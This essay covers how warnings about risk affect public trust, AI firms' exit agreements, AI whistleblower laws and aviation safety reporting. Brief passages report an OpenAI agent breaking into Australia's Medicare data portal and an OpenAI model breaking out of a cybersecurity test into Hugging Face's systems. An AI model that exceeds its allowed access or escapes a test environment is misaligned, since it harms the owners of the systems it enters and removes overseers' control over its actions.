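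People are especially angry when something that should protect them hurts them instead. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff named the wish to avoid this "betrayal aversion". In their experiments, participants wanted harsher punishment for a crime if the criminal had a duty to prevent it. They also reacted more strongly when a safety product caused the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent.

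Participants then chose between two air bags. The table gives their chances of dying in a serious crash.

| | Killed by the crash | Killed by the air bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag A | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Air bag B | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Most people chose A, although it nearly doubled their risk of death. When the researchers replaced the extra 0.01% with an equal risk that didn't involve betrayal, most people preferred the safer option.

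Anger at broken promises of protection may help to explain backlash. A lock that traps tenants in a fire would probably cause more outrage than a toaster that starts one, because the tenants were paying for the lock to keep them safe. A regulator or doctor who hides a danger also breaks a promise to protect people. But Koehler and Gershoff did not measure whether such anger lasts or leads to bans.

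Koehler and Gershoff's result also gives manufacturers a reason not to disclose risks. Knowing in advance about the safer air bag's small extra risk led participants to choose the more dangerous device. A manufacturer that disclosed such a risk could lose customers to a less safe product. Showing the total risk as well might help, but the participants had those figures and most still made the worse choice.

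### Can warnings create the fear?

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk. They argued that journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours can make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales or new laws, which may do more damage than the original event.

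A common example is the 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, where scavengers broke open an abandoned medical device and four people died. Doctors found contamination in about 250 people, but more than 100,000 queued for checks, and buyers elsewhere avoided the region's products.

Denmark had a similar scare over the HPV vaccine, although no evidence had shown the vaccine to be unsafe. According to *Vaccination against HPV*, more than 80% of Danish girls were fully vaccinated against the virus, which can cause cervical cancer, when the vaccine first came into use. From 2013 journalists reported on girls who had fallen ill some time after vaccination, and in 2015 national television broadcast a documentary suggesting that the vaccine was responsible. Vaccination coverage fell by 55% that year, according to *Vaccine confidence*. None of the other Nordic countries had such a scare. Repeating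 the facts didn't restore uptake, so health officials started a new campaign with doctors and a cancer charity.

Denmark's experience supports the fear that warnings can spread far beyond the evidence. It gives less support to the idea that officials should keep quiet, because the stories came from patients and journalists, and official silence would have left them unanswered. The theory is also hard to test, since it allows for both amplification and its opposite, and researchers often decide which has occurred after seeing the outcome. Anders af Wåhlberg and Lennart Sjöberg reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded that the media influence people's perception of risk less than many experts assume.

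### What happens when the risk is AI?

Few experiments have tested how warnings about AI affect public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat increased concern about catastrophe, but they didn't reduce concern about present harms such as bias. Jensen Huang is therefore right that such warnings can worry people. The experiments didn't test whether people trust a company more or less after it admits the danger.

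Other research on AI addresses that question less directly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to study how trust and perceived risk relate to support for slowing AI development. A survey like this can't show whether candour would change those attitudes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared an audience's opinions before and after a book talk at Harvard that March. People who attend such a talk are unlikely to be typical, and the comparison measured their views of the risk, not of the companies.

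The vaccine results may not carry over to AI either. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite reviews showing that people react worst to uncertainty caused by disagreement among experts, and often don't mind uncertainty caused by limited data. They also react better to a numerical range than to a vague verbal warning. Experts disagree widely about the risks from advanced AI, so a company that describes those risks honestly has to report the disagreement.

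### Do these effects last for years?

Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes. Stedtnitz and colleagues put only a set of questions about participants' backgrounds between their first message and the bad news, and they acknowledge that the ideal study would follow people as real news emerged. Participants also had no reason to sue anyone or campaign for a ban, and they didn't hear rival accounts from friends and politicians. The experiments are good evidence about first reactions, but they don't show whether a lost point of trust will matter in ten years.

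Studies outside the laboratory cover longer periods but can't isolate the effect of candour. *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake* (Joi, 2026) describes research that followed 1.1 million people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Many who hesitated because the vaccines were new, or because they doubted their safety or effectiveness, chose to be vaccinated as evidence became available. This suggests that support lost after an honest warning may return if the product turns out well.

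Distrust can also spread from one product to others. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group complained that important information was missing. They were explaining their own attitudes afterwards, so some may have blamed official statements for doubts they already had.

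In Finland, the distrust followed a real injury. The swine flu vaccine used there in 2009 and 2010 caused some cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, among children and teenagers. Years later, *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?* found that many of the parents interviewed still gave that vaccine's side effects as a reason for distrust. Officials didn't know about the risk of narcolepsy at the start, so they couldn't have disclosed it. They could only have warned that a new vaccine might have rare side effects that trials had missed. No experiment has followed people long enough to show whether such a warning would have preserved the parents' trust.

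## How are warnings treated in AI development?

AI developers have often warned the public about their own products, something the Atomic Energy Commission and Meta tried to avoid. Peers have ridiculed some of these warnings, and officials have called others self-serving. Some employees say their companies punished them for giving their own warnings.

### The text generator that OpenAI held back

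In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of the size and kept the full model private.

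OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Its staff knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but they hoped to gain some time and to get AI researchers to discuss when to withhold their work, as biologists and computer security experts already did.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the next day, reported that academics who worked on language were mostly negative, and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In a tweet quoted by The Next Web, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web also quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had seen the large model when no researchers he knew of had.

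Most of this was disagreement, not punishment. LeCun made a fair point with his joke. Almost anything can be misused, so the mere possibility of misuse can't justify withholding something. Withholding a model also stops other scientists from checking the results. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, even though they didn't think GPT-2 was especially risky.

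OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 they gave the August version. But outside researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

As with the two-digit years, a quiet outcome could mean that the precaution worked or that the danger was small. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and no wave of fake news followed, so GPT-2 probably wasn't very dangerous. The kinds of misuse that OpenAI feared came later, with better models. In 2024 the company reported that influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its products, though none had reached a large audience.

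Delaying GPT-2, a research model, by nine months did little harm, so the precaution was easy to justify. The greater damage may have been to OpenAI's credibility. Its representatives said they were worried about text generators in general, but many news outlets ran headlines calling GPT-2 itself too dangerous to release. People who remembered those headlines and then saw no visible harm from GPT-2 had a reason to doubt the next warning.

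### Equity in exchange for silence

OpenAI later made it expensive for former staff to criticise the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a contract that banned them from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging the ban would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper later reported that two employees had been given only a week to decide whether to sign.

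The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anybody's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts that he apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it. Days later, Gizmodo reported on leaked documents with such terms, signed by Altman and other executives, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, told a court in 2025 that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025).

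Six days after Piper's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual, and its chief strategy officer apologised for the distress caused (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). Other companies had used similar terms. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included bans on criticism and said it was removing them.

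If Altman's account is right, no one lost equity for criticising OpenAI, but the threat of losing it could still have kept people quiet. For someone with $2 million in equity, even a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000, compared with $3,000 for the engineer with the jamming door lock.

### What did "A Right to Warn" ask for?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because governments knew so little about the companies' systems. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because many of the risks that worried the signers were still legal. They asked companies to:

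1. stop banning criticism about risks, and stop using equity to punish it;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against anyone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most controversial, because it would let employees decide that the proper channels had failed. The signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed.

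Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. This fits the signers' claim that some of them feared retaliation, though they may have had other reasons for staying anonymous.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group had made few specific allegations, possibly because of the agreements they had signed. That makes their warning hard to judge, because an outsider can't tell whether someone knows of a particular danger but can't describe it, or has only a general worry. William Saunders, one of the signers, was a little more open in his Senate testimony that September. Saunders (2024) said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI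 that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person.

### Who does the law protect?

In June 2025 a group of academics advising California's governor recommended clear protection for AI whistleblowers (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). California passed a law, SB 53, that September. The table compares SB 53 with the European Union's rules and with two American bills.

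| Law or bill | Status | What the report must be about |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 itself |
| EU whistleblower directive | Due to cover the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | A breach of the act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law |
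| Bill on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Introduced in the US House in October 2026 | Wrongdoing at a company that the FTC oversees |

Under SB 53, a danger is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Even if an engineer is right that a chatbot is encouraging some teenagers to harm themselves, that danger would fall outside the definition because the injuries would happen one at a time. The protection for reports of catastrophic danger covers only employees whose job is to deal with such risks, and only reports made to certain officials or inside the company. An employee who goes to a newspaper can't rely on it, though other laws might help her if the company had also broken the law.

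The Senate bill would protect the engineer more easily, since "substantial and specific" danger is a lower standard. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, point out that federal law has long used this test for government employees. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors.

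The FTC whistleblower bill is not specific to AI. Its sponsors introduced it when a film about Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, was opening in cinemas, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

### What do the companies promise?

Several frontier labs have promised to protect staff who raise concerns. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic said that employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy, and that it wouldn't use bans on criticism to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns the same month, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing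 policy in full.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

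The companies did especially badly on independent oversight. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. An employee whose manager ignores a warning needs somebody else with the authority to act on it, and most of these policies didn't identify such a person.

These scores measure what companies have written, not what they do. A company might treat its critics well without a written policy, or publish an excellent policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues also judged a young industry by the standards of much older ones.

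### Were these people fired for warning?

Three disputes from 2026 show how difficult it is to establish retaliation:

- In January OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.
- In June a former engineer sued Elon Musk's company xAI. He says it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, including about safety and discriminatory bias (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He now runs a think tank on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).
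- In October three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, as Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports.

When an employee is dismissed soon after raising a safety concern, the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses 3% of its staff each year for ordinary reasons, and 200 employees raise a safety concern. About six of them would lose their jobs within a year even if nobody held the concerns against them. Outsiders could learn more by comparing the dismissal rates of employees who raised concerns and similar employees who didn't, but companies don't publish those figures.

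OpenAI's explanation in the October case is particularly hard to assess. Someone who warns outsiders about an AI system usually has to tell them something about it, so the same act may be both a warning and a leak. The company has good reasons to protect some secrets, since a stolen model could be dangerous. But if any leak justifies dismissal, a company can punish almost any detailed warning without admitting that it objects to warnings.

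### Eleven hundred signatures

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI.

The letter's 1,100 signers were more than 80 times the number who had signed "A Right to Warn" two years earlier, in 2024, which suggests that employees have become much more willing to express worries in public. But the industry had also grown, and a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people for signing the same letter. "A Right to Warn" accused AI companies of silencing its 13 signers, while the newer letter asked a government to act, and within weeks some of the signers' own chief executives were calling for much the same thing. The newer letter is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to one engineer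 who reported that her employer's next model was unsafe.

A single employee can still have a lot of influence by leaving. In September 2026, three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks, the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

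### Is it a warning or regulatory capture?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. He opposes a general pause, but in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

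David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the agency meant to regulate it. People also use it for established companies that seek rules to keep competitors out.

The best argument for Sacks's charge is that rules often cost small companies proportionally more. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a lab with $500 million would spend 10%. The government would probably also need the leading labs' help to decide which models are dangerous, because those labs know the most about the models. Support from four rival executives doesn't refute the charge, because all four might gain if newcomers found it harder to catch up.

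The charge fits the waiting period less well. If one lab is six months ahead of another and both have to wait 90 days at the same stage, the gap stays the same, so the leader gains nothing from the rule. If a foreign rival doesn't have to wait, the leader loses 90 days to it each time. A company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask for such a rule, or to give officials the power to stop its own training.

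Amodei's defenders can also point out that people without an AI company to protect have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI, endorsed "A Right to Warn", which criticised AI companies. The danger could be real even if Amodei would profit from the law. His financial interest is mainly a reason to check how the law treats small developers and who would employ the evaluators.

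### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent made by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher measures on AI.

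The three months of silence probably contributed to the planned crackdown, especially since the direct effects were minor. But most governments would be angry if a foreign company's software broke into a health system, even if the company told them the next morning. A late disclosure also isn't always a cover-up, because a company may need time to discover what its agent did.

A rough comparison is an American case from the following month, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident became public quickly, and by 23 July a member of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A bipartisan bill proposed audits and transparency reports, though it came from a broader draft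 law and may owe less to the hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). So an incident can prompt demands for new laws even when it is disclosed quickly.

OpenAI has since become more open. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It isn't yet clear whether this has earned OpenAI any trust, but other companies and governments can now look for the same problems.

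### Would the public have turned against AI anyway?

Many Americans were uneasy about AI before most of these events. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, taken before the exit agreements became public, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. In October 2026 AP-NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

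People's reasons for disliking AI mostly have little to do with hidden research. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes widespread anger about jobs, surveillance and seemingly unaccountable billionaires. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favorably than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 poll, human extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This fits poorly with Jensen Huang's view that talk of an apocalypse turns people against the technology, because if such talk were the main cause, more people would presumably name extinction as their main worry.

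Warnings may still have a strong effect on a few people. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk from AI and had used the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Transformer reports that many strangers online celebrated it.

In September 2026, New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Schools had their own reasons to act, since teachers could see how pupils were using chatbots and didn't need a leaked document to find out.

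In November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These warnings were public, unlike the internal research that plaintiffs used in the cases against Meta. Even if the suit fails, cautious lawyers may now advise executives to say less.

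| Reaction | What prompted it | Would it have happened without secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew its exit terms | Leaked contracts | No, because the secret was itself the complaint |
| House "kill switch" bill | The Hugging Face break-in | Probably |
| Australia's planned measures | The Medicare breach and its late disclosure | Probably, though perhaps in a milder form |
| School bans | Pupils' use of chatbots | Yes |
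| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Fear of advanced AI, and executives' public warnings | Yes |

These judgements are rough, since we can't know how people would have reacted in 2026 if OpenAI had been more candid. But except in the case of the exit terms, concealment seems to have made reactions worse without being their main cause.

Public hostility had not stopped people from using AI either. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The number doubled between August 2024 and February 2025, soon after news coverage of the exit agreements and "A Right to Warn". By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI of some kind.

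The ChatGPT figures end before the break-ins of 2026, so they can't show whether the break-ins put anybody off. As with Instagram, use is also a poor measure of approval. People's votes may be a better guide, particularly where the industry needs permission to build. A company can release a new chatbot without local approval, but it often needs that approval to build a data centre, which gives opponents some of the power that reactor licensing once gave critics of nuclear energy.

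## What makes it safe to raise downsides?

A ban on retaliation is useful only if people then speak up and somebody acts on what they say. An anonymous hotline might encourage people to report their worries without ensuring that anybody reads them. Even a conscientious manager can't fix a fault if her staff hide it from her.

Air crashes show that people can speak up about a danger without being listened to. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, examined transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents and found that crew members had raised concerns in all but two. They conclude that crews need to get better at listening. Training seems to have improved both speaking up and listening, but only in countries where people are fairly comfortable questioning a superior. The study covers only accidents, so it leaves out flights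 where a co-pilot's warning prevented one.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains. NASA has run one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, pays for it.

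NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anybody else sends it to NASA, which has no power to punish them.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of the report. Staff delete anything that could identify the people involved and destroy the original.
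4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the office that draws the charts. NASA can't order them to do anything.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter prints extracts.

The FAA promises not to punish anyone on the basis of a safety report sent to NASA. If it learns of a pilot's mistake in another way, it may still record a violation. But the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold. The pilot must have acted inadvertently, had no recorded violation in the previous five years, and sent NASA a report within ten days. The incident also can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

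AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat* warns American pilots that filing a report gives them immunity only if they acted inadvertently. In 1979 a Western Airlines captain landed a Boeing 737 in the wrong Wyoming town, and he later claimed immunity because he had filed a report. An appeals court ruled against him in 1982. It reasoned that a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but a person who balances the cup on the edge of a table has not.

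People do use the system. NASA received 9,881 reports in April 2026 and issued 52 alerts, according to its *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Most reporters don't write to NASA directly, however. NASA's *Supporting Statement* (2025) forecast about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 85% of them forwarded by airlines that had collected them from their own staff. Processing them costs roughly $3 million a year, or $24 a report.

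Some alerts lead to fixes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA says reports also influenced a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical times.

It is much harder to show that the system saves lives, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, simulators and collision warnings have also improved. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by European pilots, found that confidential reporting helped airlines learn, but that they still missed chances to learn, especially when a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident.

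### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, later told Congress that from February 2020 to October 2024 pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport through a programme for airline staff (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received others.

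Controllers at the airport had also spoken up. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the helicopter route beside the airport. Senior managers did neither and, members recalled, never explained why. The group then asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations as part of the accident's probable cause.

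Aviation's reporting systems collected warnings before the crash, but the people who received them did too little. Hindsight makes 85 reports stand out from the hundreds of thousands that pilots filed about other things. But the controllers had already identified a hotspot at the crash site, and radar data showed helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times from 2018 to early 2025.

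### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Safety specialists call the principle behind the FAA's immunity "just culture". It means that an organisation punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. A common version, which the engineer David Marx popularised in American hospitals, adds a category between the two.

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A mechanic forgets to tighten a bolt | Support the mechanic, and change the job so that somebody would notice a loose bolt |
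| Risky habit | The mechanic skips a check that everybody skips | Coach the mechanic, and find out why people skip it |
| Recklessness | The mechanic knows that the bolt is loose and signs the aircraft off anyway | Punish the mechanic |

People can be required to report incidents and still be protected from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that European aviation law makes reporting some incidents mandatory, and combines this duty with just culture and the removal of names.

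The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who decides whether someone was reckless matters more than how recklessness is defined. If a manager embarrassed by a report can decide alone that the reporter was reckless, staff will expect to be blamed. Hindsight also makes a gamble look more reckless after a crash. One safeguard is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing.

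A "just culture" mostly protects people who admit their own mistakes. The engineer who found the jamming door lock had made no mistake and was criticising her superiors' design, so a promise to forgive honest errors would not have helped her.

### Would rival technology companies share warnings?

Competing airlines benefit from sharing safety reports because they use the same airports and often the same aircraft, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. Reporting a confusing runway marking gives away no secrets, but an AI company that explains how its model got round a safeguard might reveal how it trains models or show attackers what to try. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which surveyed the ways people can report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share these reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

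Airlines had a common interest in avoiding disasters in 1974, but United's warning still didn't reach TWA. That changed when a neutral body began to collect reports. AI companies also have some common interest in avoiding disasters, since a ban after one company's accident could affect them all. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that AI would likewise need investigators separate from both the companies and the regulator, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

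Immunity would be harder to copy because it protects a pilot's licence, whereas an AI engineer usually needs protection from an employer. That is a matter for whistleblower law. Regulators could offer immunity to companies instead, but a company might then report a serious failure mainly to avoid a fine.

### Appointing a critic

Some organisations try to make criticism safe by assigning somebody to do it. This person, the devil's advocate, argues against the group's preferred plan, whatever he or she thinks of it. Since everybody knows it is a role, nobody should hold the criticism against the person.

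The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether appointing a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favored a low figure and found that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high figure, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical because the researchers had written them in advance. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more original thoughts, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

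In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then counted and rated the solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent again did better than devil's advocacy, even when people knew that the devil's advocate believed the argument. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

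Despite these results, a devil's advocate may still be useful when nobody disagrees. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared two forms of organised dissent in 25 groups. Groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer. The study didn't compare either method with sincere dissent.

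Nemeth's experiments were also too short for the dissenter to suffer for disagreeing. At work, a sincere critic stimulates more thought than someone assigned to argue the other side, but risks being disliked more. A manager could get some of the benefits of both by finding out who already has doubts and formally asking that person to present them. A manager can do something similar with a premortem, by asking everybody for reasons the plan might fail.

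### Why better teams can report more mistakes

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, an American researcher who studies organisations, expected good hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with medicines. She compared eight units in two hospitals and found that the units with better leadership and teamwork had higher recorded error rates. A colleague who hadn't seen the error rates then visited the units. Nurses discussed their mistakes openly in some units and hid them for fear of blame in others. The open units tended to have higher recorded error rates.

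Suppose staff on one hospital ward feel safe reporting mistakes and record 16 of the 20 they make in a month, while staff on another are afraid to and record eight of 40. A director who rewards the ward with fewer recorded mistakes will reward the more dangerous one and teach staff on the other to report less. Similarly, OpenAI's publication of 19 incidents doesn't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that publishes none.

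Edmondson used the term "psychological safety" for a shared belief that team members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without suffering for it. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their mistakes, and teams that did more to learn performed better. These are correlations, and success may also make people feel safer.

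Creating psychological safety is harder than measuring it. In 2020 Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve it or to get people to speak up in healthcare, including workshops, videos and simulated emergencies. Some helped and others didn't, and few studies measured what people did afterwards rather than how they said they felt. The reviewers doubted that education alone could change such deep habits. A nurse may hear in a workshop that questions are welcome, but she will probably learn more from how her colleagues are treated when they ask them.

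### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, giving them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. By September 2024 the programme had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. A reward that size can make up for a ruined career, which laws against retaliation often fail to do.

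Rewards seem to help expose fraud. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how large American corporate frauds became public. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

The main objection to big rewards is that they attract weak claims. The commission received a flood of tips in the 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than half of them. The flood is therefore weak evidence of how most people respond to rewards, though it shows that a few people can easily waste an agency's time. The commission can now bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos reported better evidence in 2021, from court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could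 expect to gain under the law on fraud against the government. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in a settlement, whereas a rush of weak claims would have lowered that share.

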